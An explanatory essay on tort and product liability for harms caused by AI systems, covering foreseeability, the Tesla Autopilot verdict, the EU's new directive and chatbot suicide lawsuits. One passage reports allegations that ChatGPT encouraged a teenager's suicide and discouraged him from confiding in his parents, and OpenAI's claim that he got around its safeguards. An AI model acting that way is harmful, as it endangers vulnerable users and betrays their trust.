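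Suppose a robot delivers meals in a nursing home, using software that has learned to move through crowded corridors. It reacts to its own reflection in a newly polished lift door, reverses quickly and knocks down a resident, who breaks her hip. The robot never did this in testing, and none of its developers imagined it would.

### The parts of a negligence claim

To win, the resident has to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable company would have, that the breach caused her injury, and that she suffered damage. American courts divide causation into factual causation (the injury would not have happened without the breach) and proximate causation (the injury is closely enough connected to the breach for liability to be fair). *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) explains that foreseeability matters for duty,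 breach and proximate causation.

The judge decides the question of duty, which concerns whether the developer should have had people like the resident in mind. Arizona and Wisconsin courts leave foreseeability out of this decision, while New York courts look closely at the facts of the case and may dismiss a claim before a jury hears it.

The jury usually decides whether a developer breached its duty of care. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent if *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a rear sensor costs $200 per robot and a serious injury costs $300,000. If a reasonable developer would have estimated a 1 in 500 chance that a robot without the sensor would seriously injure someone during its working life, *PL* is $600 and leaving out the sensor is negligent. If the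 reasonable estimate was 1 in 10,000, *PL* is $30 and leaving it out is not negligent.

The jury is supposed to use the probability of harm that was foreseeable before the accident. Kowert (2017), in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, warns that this is difficult with software, because after an accident a few extra lines of code sound like a very cheap precaution. A good overall safety record may not help the developer much. Even if a care-home robot knocks down fewer residents than hurried human staff do, the jury compares it with the same robot plus a sensor.

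For proximate causation, the jury considers whether the injury was of the same general kind as the risk that made the developer's conduct careless.

### Two classic cases

*Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928) is about an unforeseeable victim. A railway guard caused a passenger's package to fall. It contained fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. New York's highest court ruled, in an opinion by Judge Benjamin Cardozo, that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen that the guard's act would endanger someone standing where she was. Judge William Andrews dissented, arguing that people owe a duty of care to everyone and that a jury should decide whether an injury is too remote from the act for liability.

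In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), the same court considered the case of a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medication, had a seizure and crashed into a construction site. The car hit a worker, who was burned by boiling-hot liquid and caught fire. He sued the contractor for failing to secure the site. The court left foreseeability to the jury, and ruled that the contractor could be liable even if it could not have anticipated exactly how the accident would happen. Contractors put up barriers because cars sometimes leave the road, and a good barrier protects workers whatever caused the car to do so.

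The resident's case is more like Derdiarian's. The developer's lawyers will argue that nobody could have foreseen a robot reversing away from its reflection in a polished lift door, while hers will argue that anyone could have foreseen a robot moving suddenly and knocking down a frail person. No formula determines how generally to describe the accident, but the available precautions help to decide. A rear sensor or a lower reversing speed would have protected her whatever made the robot reverse, so the developer did not need to foresee the reflection.

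English law raises the same problem. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice supports, published a legal statement on harms by AI, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement is not law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026) notes that English judges have adopted earlier ones. The statement concludes that developers and deployers are likely to be liable for harm by AI acting autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable, according to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*. That exception has to be narrow, because the draft statement defined AI partly by an unpredictable relationship between input and output, as CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains. If every unpredicted output counted as an unforeseeable harm, hardly anyone would be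 liable.

### Does unpredictable behaviour break the chain of responsibility?

Developers may argue that a learned system's behaviour is a superseding cause, an event so unforeseeable that it relieves an earlier careless party of liability. In a 1910 Kentucky case, a railway carelessly spilled petrol in a street. The court held that the railway would escape liability if a stranger had ignited the petrol on purpose, but not if the stranger had done so carelessly while lighting a cigar.

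Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* suggests that courts could treat a learning system's experiences in the same way, because even the most careful designer cannot control or predict what the system will encounter after release. Bathaee's *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* makes the stronger argument that if even the creator of an AI system can't foresee its effects, a reasonable person can't either.

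Scherer's argument applies only to systems that keep learning in use. Many do not. Their developer trains them, fixes their behaviour and sends out updates, and so also chooses the experience that shapes them. Scherer also concedes that designers intend such systems to act in unforeseen ways, even if they do not intend the particular act. Bathaee's argument is more convincing for the trading software in many of his examples, which might discover a strategy that nobody had thought of. It is weak for a heavy machine, because the robot's developers could foresee that it might hit someone behind it, although they could not foresee why it would reverse.

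Kowert rejects the superseding-cause argument as a complete defence. Courts increasingly apply the ordinary test of foreseeability, and someone with a duty to guard against an event cannot use that event as an excuse. Judge Richard Posner's example is a zoo that lets a tiger escape and then blames the tiger for mauling people. The argument may still succeed in some cases, especially if a stranger deliberately commits a crime. In 1996 the US Supreme Court noted that at least 44 of the 46 states that let juries divide fault still recognised superseding causes.

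Kowert expects juries to divide the fault in most AI cases. Suppose a jury awards the resident $500,000 and assigns 10% of the fault to the developer and 90% to the nursing home, which had ignored an instruction to keep the robot away from mirrors. In some states the developer would pay $50,000. In states with full joint and several liability, the resident could collect the whole sum from the developer, which would then have to recover $450,000 from the nursing home.

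### Unpredictability as a choice

Abungu argues that developers should not benefit from unpredictability they created in AI agents that carry out long tasks with little or no supervision. The first premise is that these agents are opaque and autonomous because of design choices. Developers use neural networks instead of simpler models that people could inspect because neural networks perform better, and they deliberately let an agent work out how to reach a goal. The second premise is that the law rightly protects people's bodies more than companies' profits.

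In one of Abungu's examples, an AI agent that schedules operations gives a heart patient too low a priority, and the patient dies. A court that examines the facts closely at the duty stage might accept that nobody could have anticipated this particular scheduling error, and dismiss the case. Abungu wants such courts to recognise a duty whenever an agent injures someone through misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended). The family would still have to convince a jury that the developer was careless and that the death was not too remote a consequence of that carelessness.

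The first premise is only partly true. Developers do choose neural networks, but nobody knows how to write a readable set of rules that recognises a child in city traffic as well as a neural network does. If a system built on such rules would injure more people, choosing the neural network was not careless. The argument is stronger when applied to other choices, such as where to release the system, how much power to give it and which independent checks to add.

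Abungu's reform would also make more difference to hospital software than to robots. Since *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), American courts have recognised that a manufacturer can owe a duty of care to anyone its carelessly made product could foreseeably injure. The robot's developer would therefore find it hard to deny owing the resident a duty.

### The foreseeability paradox

Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that the companies best placed to foresee a harm have the least incentive to look for it. Rane says ordinary people cannot foresee AI's stranger mistakes because they expect it to think like a human. For example, one image classifier seemed to recognise wolves but had learned to recognise snow in the background. Developers could discover such flaws with enough time and money, Rane says, but they benefit from not looking because it is easier to call a danger unforeseeable if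 nobody has tested for it.

Ignorance is no defence in itself, because negligence covers what a reasonable developer would have known. But it can still save a developer money. Suppose a safety test costs $100,000 and has a 10% chance of revealing a defect that would cost $500,000 to fix, or cause $3 million in injuries if it stayed in the product. Testing and fixing would cost $150,000 on average ($100,000 + 10% × $500,000) and prevent injuries worth $300,000 (10% × $3 million), so society is better off if the developer tests.

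But if the developer doesn't test, injured people have to prove what a proper test would have found. If they succeed in only one case in five, the developer pays an average of $60,000, so not testing saves it $90,000.

The paradox is therefore possible, but developers look for potential harms more than Rane suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic have published failure rates for conversations about suicide, although Rane claims that the main chatbot companies publish no tests of how their systems could go wrong. However, the two companies choose their own tests, and companies in other fields, including most American robotaxi operators, are more secretive.

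Rane also says the precise cause of the Uber crash in Tempe is still unclear, but federal investigators traced the software's failure to the way it tracked the pedestrian. They could do so because they had the vehicle's data, which an injured person's lawyers may struggle to get. The crash is therefore better evidence for Rane's demand that companies disclose more than for the claim that nobody can explain what AI does.

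### Safety documents as evidence

A company that does look for dangers leaves a record, and in an American lawsuit the other side can demand relevant internal documents before the trial. Suppose the resident's lawyers find three:

- a hazard analysis that lists "robot reverses into person" as a severe hazard, although nobody fitted a rear sensor
- an incident report about a near miss in another nursing home two months earlier
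- an email in which an engineer asks for a lower reversing speed and a manager replies that the change would delay the launch

The hazard analysis is evidence that the developer foresaw this kind of harm. The incident report supports a higher estimate of *P*, the probability of harm, in Hand's formula, and the email shows that a precaution was available and why the manager rejected it. Together, these documents might justify punitive damages, which American courts generally reserve for conduct worse than ordinary carelessness, such as disregarding a known danger.

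Uber's training exercises were evidence of this kind. They had prepared its operators for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, so the company could hardly have argued that a pedestrian doing so in Tempe was unforeseeable.

The same kinds of documents can help a careful developer. If the hazard analysis had led the company to add a rear sensor and run thorough tests, it would be good evidence of reasonable care. A long analysis will include almost any accident, so an entry proves only that someone thought of the danger. The jury still has to decide whether the company dealt with it reasonably.

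Some rules protect companies that learn from an accident. Under the federal rules of evidence, a repair made after an accident can't be used to prove negligence, so the developer can fit rear sensors the next day without admitting fault. Congress has also barred lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in damages suits, though they can still use the underlying facts. Neither rule covers a hazard analysis done before the accident.

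Rane gives reasons to think this discourages companies from looking for defects, but no measurements. Companies also have good reasons to look. Fixing a defect before launch is usually cheaper, industry standards call for hazard analysis, and a jury may well consider a company careless for skipping it. More likely, engineers will look but write less down, or send awkward findings to the company's lawyers to keep them confidential. This is dangerous too, because the next engineer may never learn of the warning.

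### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone is responsible when a learning machine does harm. Andreas Matthias called this lack of a responsible person the "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that the makers of a learning machine lose control of it as its behaviour depends more on what it has learned.

Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose such a weapon kills surrendering soldiers, though its programmers did not tell it to and its commander could not have predicted that it would. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using these weapons is wrong, because a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths. Huberman has a similar concern about accidents, which may be impossible to trace to a wrongful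 act by any designer, manufacturer or user.

The strongest reply is that people choose to release an unpredictable machine, and they can foresee that it might hurt someone. A person who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground is partly to blame if it bites a child. Similarly, the developers did not control how the robot reacted to its reflection, but they did decide to let it reverse quickly among frail people.

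This does not always make the developer negligent. Some injury is foreseeable whenever a company puts thousands of machines into use, so negligence also requires the risk to be unreasonable. If the developer had tested thoroughly and fitted every sensible safeguard, the resident's fall might be nobody's fault, like a crash after a careful driver's tyre bursts. The reply also leaves part of Sparrow's problem unsolved, because a commander who releases an unpredictable weapon may be guilty of recklessness, which is different from deciding to kill prisoners.

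Responsibility is also harder to assign when several companies are involved. Scherer quotes the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who points out that some injury from a new technology is always foreseeable, but that each potential defendant may not be able to foresee how and when it will happen. One company may have trained the robot's vision model, another built the robot, and the nursing home polished the door. *Locating fault for AI harms* (Fraser and Suzor, 2025) therefore uses systems theory to analyse foreseeability and fault across the whole chain. The British taskforce believes that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms downstream. If so, the company that puts such a model into a robot has more reason to check how the two work together.

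### A duty to test, a presumption of fault or strict liability

Legislators could require developers to test their systems and publish the results. In the earlier example, an expected penalty of more than $90,000 for skipping the test would make testing the cheaper choice. Rane also proposes that courts presume that AI is less predictable than humans and does not belong in decisions that could seriously harm people. A developer could rebut these presumptions with published results, independent tests on realistic uses, data that others can check, and a new review for each new use. The second presumption seems too broad, because it would count against a driverless car even if human drivers injured far more people. A duty to test would not help the resident if the robot's reaction was too rare for any reasonable test to reveal.

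Under a presumption of fault, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. American courts already shift the burden of proof in some cases where the defendant's conduct has made the facts hard to establish. Abungu cites *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), in which a father and son drowned in a hotel pool. The hotel had not provided a lifeguard, so there was no witness, and the court required the hotel to prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths. A developer that runs no tests creates a similar gap in the evidence. If a presumption meant that such a developer lost 80% of cases instead of 20%, not testing would cost it $240,000 on average, more than the $150,000 for testing and fixing.

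Strict liability would make the developer pay even if it had been careful. Existing strict product liability also requires a defect. A developer that hadn't looked for the risk would then pay the full $300,000, so ignorance would no longer save it money. The main objection is that liability for truly unforeseeable harm cannot make anyone more careful. Kowert adds that fear of large judgments could drive small companies out of the market while large ones stay.

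Scherer proposes a compromise in which a government agency certifies AI systems. Makers of certified systems would be liable only for negligence, while makers of uncertified ones would be strictly liable. This would reward companies for showing their evidence to the agency, but it would work only if the agency had the expertise to judge that evidence.

For machines that can injure people, a presumption of fault is probably the smallest change that would give developers an incentive to look for dangers. The resident would still get no compensation from the developer if the developer proved that it had taken every reasonable precaution.

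## Who pays when an AI system injures or kills?

Someone hurt by a machine can often claim compensation from its maker without proving that anyone was careless. Under strict product liability, the maker has to pay if the product was defective and the defect caused the injury. The nursing-home resident who broke her hip when a robot backed away from its own reflection could win even against a developer that had tested the robot thoroughly. She would still have to show that the robot was defective, and it is not obvious what counts as a defect in learned software.

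### Three kinds of defect

American courts recognise three kinds:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the design in one particular item, such as a robot that left the factory with a loose brake cable.
- A design defect makes the whole product line unsafe, as when no robot has a rear sensor.
- A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger, for instance that mirrors confuse the robot.

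The category of defect determines what the victim has to prove. A victim can prove a manufacturing defect by showing that the robot differs from its blueprint, however careful the factory was. For a design defect, Florida courts use two tests. One is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. The other is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Under either test, the victim needs expert witnesses.

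A learned error resembles a manufacturing defect in that the developer wanted the robot to ignore reflections and training produced something else. It also resembles a design defect, because every robot with the same software has the same error. In a case about Tesla's Autopilot, the victims' lawyers argued that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects. Judge Beth Bloom called this argument "specious" in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), because nothing suggested that the car differed from the design Tesla intended.

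That leaves victims with the harder tests. A missing rear sensor is easy to explain to a jury. To challenge the learned part, the resident's lawyers might have to show that different training data would have prevented her fall without causing other accidents, and proving that could require retraining the network. It is usually cheaper to criticise the rest of the design, such as where the system can operate and how it monitors its users. Warnings help little, since a developer cannot warn of an error it has not found, and the resident would never have seen the manual.

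### The crash in Key Largo

The Autopilot case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged. The system limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

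McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at that speed. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave no warning and did not use its emergency brakes.

In three months of owning his Tesla, the driver had received 23 "strikeouts" from Autopilot for inattentive driving, many less than ten minutes apart. He would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and continue using Autopilot. On his last trip, he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla had recorded the misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

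The victims' lawyers said the design lacked a location limit (geofencing) that would have kept Autopilot off that road, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Their strongest argument was about the location limit. Tesla wrote in its manual that the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on an unlit two-lane road where pedestrians often walked. The braking argument was weaker because one of their two main experts had never concluded that the brakes should have triggered.

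Their experts also conceded that a location limit would not have stopped McGee from speeding up, and that he could have dropped his phone in any car. They answered that Autopilot had made him complacent. He had thought of it as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and without it he would probably have been watching the road. Bloom ruled that an injury can have more than one legal cause and left the question to a jury.

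The warning claim also went to trial. Bloom found that the messages on the car's screen were instructions and not adequate warnings, because they did not mention injury or death. The manual did, but drivers could read it only on the touchscreen. An expert testified that it was hard to find there, and McGee had not read the relevant pages.

### How the jury reached $243 million

On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla liable. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, and put the victims' losses at $129 million. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) gives the parents' share as $59 million.

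| | Losses | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.57 million |

Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share of the damages, so Tesla does not owe the remaining $86.43 million. McGee had settled with the victims separately.

The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, against Tesla alone. The victims' lawyers had argued that Tesla knew as early as 2016 that drivers were misusing Autopilot. After a fatal crash that year, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that six carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla did not respond. The lawyers said Tesla delayed a fix until its 2023 recall so that its cars could keep collecting data.

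Tesla could have paid much less. It had refused to settle for $60 million before the trial, Fortune (2025) reports.

Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or cut the damages. It pointed out that the jury had awarded Angulo $70 million when his lawyers had requested $54 million. Bloom refused in a decision made public on 20 February 2026. As Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports, she wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

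The two sides also fought over the car's data. Tesla notes in its motion that the court had earlier rejected a claim that the company withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. But Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "deliberate" violations. Tesla had told the victims that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher recovered them.

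### The appeal

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending on its website, where the latest entry is from July 2026.

Tesla mainly argues that McGee alone caused the crash, because he was steering with one hand and pressing the accelerator, and no car in 2019 would have stopped for him. Florida law judges a design by the state of the art when the product was made. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, adds that none of the three missing features was customary at the time. It also argues that Tesla might have avoided liability by selling the same car with no driver assistance, so the verdict penalizes carmakers for adding safety features.

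The point about 2019 cars is convincing for the brakes but much less so for the other two features. General Motors had been selling Super Cruise, which worked only on mapped highways and watched the driver with a camera, since 2017. The tax argument holds only if Autopilot made this driver safer on this road. If the victims are right that it made him stop watching, Tesla is paying for a danger it added.

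The punitive damages are easier to challenge. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which its courts compare to manslaughter. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law firm, argues that a company that met industry standards, worked to reduce misuse and bore a minority of the fault cannot have been that culpable. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. The 23 strikeouts may distinguish the two cases, because Tesla's own system had repeatedly detected this driver misusing Autopilot.

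Tesla and its supporters also dispute how Bloom calculated the cap on punitive damages, which Florida sets at three times the compensatory damages. Bloom used the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. Tesla and its supporters say only Tesla's own $42.57 million counts, and they cite a 2023 Florida Supreme Court decision that used the reduced sum. The Chamber gives the example of a company that is 1% responsible for a $1 million loss. The company would owe $10,000 in compensation, but by Bloom's method it could owe another $3 million in punitive damages. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages in this case to the amount of the compensatory damages.

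| If the Eleventh Circuit... | Tesla pays |
|---|---|
| upholds everything | $242.57 million |
| applies the cap to Tesla's share | $170.28 million |
| limits punitive damages to Tesla's share | $85.14 million |
| strikes out the punitive damages | $42.57 million |
| finds that Tesla was not liable | Nothing |

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have backed Tesla too. A Florida bill that would have limited the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

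### The European Union's new directive

The European Union (EU) is replacing its 1985 product liability law with Directive 2024/2853, which covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive settles several questions that American courts still argue about. Software counts as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or over the internet, unless it is free, open-source software developed outside any commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after the sale.

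Suppose a company starts selling the nursing-home robot in Europe in January 2027, and the resident breaks her hip there that summer. Her claim would go roughly as follows.

She first presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a nurse's statement and the hospital records. The court can then order the developer to disclose the evidence it has, including sensor logs and test results, in a form she can understand. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective.

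The court also presumes a defect if the robot failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Reversing into a frail person may well count as an obvious malfunction. Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if such defects typically cause that kind of injury. If the technology is so complex that it is still excessively difficult for her to prove the defect or that it caused her injury, she needs to show only that what she cannot prove is likely. The developer can rebut all these presumptions.

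Suppose the error came from a software update in March. Under the 1985 law, the developer could have argued that the robot was safe when it left the factory. The new directive removes that defence for updates under the manufacturer's control and for failure to supply updates needed for safety. The developer can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is objective, so the defence does not help a company that failed to look. Engineers have long known that mirrors cause sensor errors, so the defence would probably fail.

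The nursing home may share the blame, which in some American states would reduce what the developer pays. Under the directive, that would not reduce what the developer owes her, although the developer can try to recover money from the home. By the same rule, Tesla would have owed the Key Largo victims their whole loss, not just a third of it. But the amount would probably have been far lower, because European courts award much less for such losses and the directive provides only for compensation.

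It does little for someone who wants to sue the nursing home itself. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have eased the burden of proof in negligence claims, including claims against organisations that use AI. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against users of AI therefore still depend on each country's law.

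National implementation could also leave gaps. Governments have until 9 December 2026 to write the product liability directive into national law, and a victim generally cannot enforce an unimplemented directive against a private company. France implemented the 1985 version ten years late. In some circumstances, countries may also abolish the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, so the same rare learned error could lead to compensation in one country but not another.

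### Is a chatbot a product?

A chatbot is software, but the harm comes from what it writes, and courts have traditionally not treated words as products. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, instead of two to five minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, and the EU's new product liability directive also excludes mere information. If a chatbot gave the same advice, a court would have to decide whether to treat the advice as part of the software or as information.

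American courts have begun to consider this question in lawsuits over suicides. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, took his own life in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on the company's app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of reliable age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment.

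The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The ruling does not bind other courts, though they can follow it.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is a harder test of the same distinction. Adam Raine, who was 16, died in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. His parents sued in a California court that August, alleging negligence and defects in ChatGPT's design and warnings. They claim that the chatbot encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in them. In November 2025, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

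The argument from the terms of use is weak on foreseeability, because OpenAI's own figures show how common such conversations are. Causation is much easier to dispute, particularly if he was at risk before he used the chatbot. The design argument is strongest where an alternative is easy to describe, such as ending a conversation or alerting a parent once a child has mentioned suicide repeatedly. A complaint that particular sentences were harmful is closer to the horseradish case.

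### Britain's insurers pay first

All these victims have to pursue a claim against a company over a defect before they get any money. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 spares victims of self-driving cars in Great Britain most of that work. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer has to compensate the injured person, who does not need to prove a defect or carelessness. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

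Suppose a driverless car injures a cyclist. The insurer pays her, then claims against the carmaker. Establishing whether a sensor or a software update caused the crash may take years, but the cyclist does not have to wait. The insurer can afford experts and handles enough claims to notice if one model crashes more than others. If the cyclist was partly to blame, she gets less. The insurer may also refuse to pay the car's owner if the owner knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update.

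The rule applies only to vehicles that the government has approved as self-driving, and the full approval system is not yet in force. It would not cover a car like McGee's, because a person using driver assistance is still driving. But British law requires every driver to have unlimited cover for injuring other people, so in Britain McGee's insurer would have compensated Angulo. Florida did not require most drivers to have such cover in 2019, and gaps like this give American victims a strong reason to sue the carmaker.

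### Victims of military systems

People injured by military AI rarely win compensation in court. People generally cannot sue a government without its consent. The United States consented to many injury claims in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, but the Act excludes claims that arise from combat in wartime and claims that arise in a foreign country. American soldiers also cannot sue under the Act for injuries connected with their service.

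The manufacturer has its own protection, the government-contractor defence. It comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), about a Marine pilot who drowned after a helicopter crash because he could not open the escape hatch. The Supreme Court ruled that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that the contractor knew about but the government did not.

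Those conditions are hard to apply to learned software. The Pentagon cannot approve everything a neural network has learned in the way it can approve the drawing of a hatch. If the Pentagon specified only an accuracy target, a victim's family could argue that it never approved the behaviour that caused the death.

That argument might fail if the death happened in combat. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, which its crew had mistaken for a fighter, and killed all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the government and the companies that had built the ship's Aegis air-defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims in 1992 because of the combat exception. The United States paid $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims under a 1996 settlement with Iran.

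Armies sometimes make voluntary payments as well. After the attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the United States paid $6,000 for each person killed. Families of the children who died at the school in Minab would face the same obstacles in an American court, even if they could prove that software had selected the target.

### Does liability make products safer?

In theory, a company that has to pay for injuries will spend money to prevent them. The evidence for this is mixed, and hardly any of it concerns AI.

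The best natural experiment on manufacturer liability comes from small aircraft. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over planes more than 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) compared planes on either side of that age limit. The probability of an accident fell by about 13.6% when manufacturers were shielded, whereas it should have risen if liability had been keeping the old planes safe. Owners who could no longer sue the manufacturer flew less at night, filed more flight plans and retired old aircraft.

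This shows that shifting the cost to users can make them more careful. It does not show that makers ignore liability, because the planes were already built and the law could not change their design. Drivers like McGee might also become more careful if the cost shifted to them, but the residents of a nursing home or a couple standing beside a parked car can do almost nothing to protect themselves from someone else's machine.

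The effect of liability on innovation depends on how high the liability costs are. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* that companies with low or moderate liability costs spent more on research as those costs rose, while very high costs reduced that spending. Galasso and Luo (2022) found in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* that innovation in medical implants fell sharply after lawsuits over failed implants reached the suppliers of their plastics. A company that sells a general-purpose AI model to robot makers is in a similar position to those suppliers, and might refuse to sell to anyone whose product could injure people.

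Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that lawsuits do little to make widely sold products safer, because regulators and worried customers already put pressure on the maker. They estimate that every dollar a victim receives costs about another dollar in legal and administrative expenses. Their argument is weaker where regulators have little information, or where the victims are bystanders, whose safety customers may not care about.

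Tesla added checks on drivers in its December 2023 recall, after an investigation by the federal vehicle regulator and more than a year and a half before the verdict in the Autopilot case. The lawsuit had been pending since 2021 and may have added to the pressure on Tesla, but nobody can separate its effect from the regulator's.
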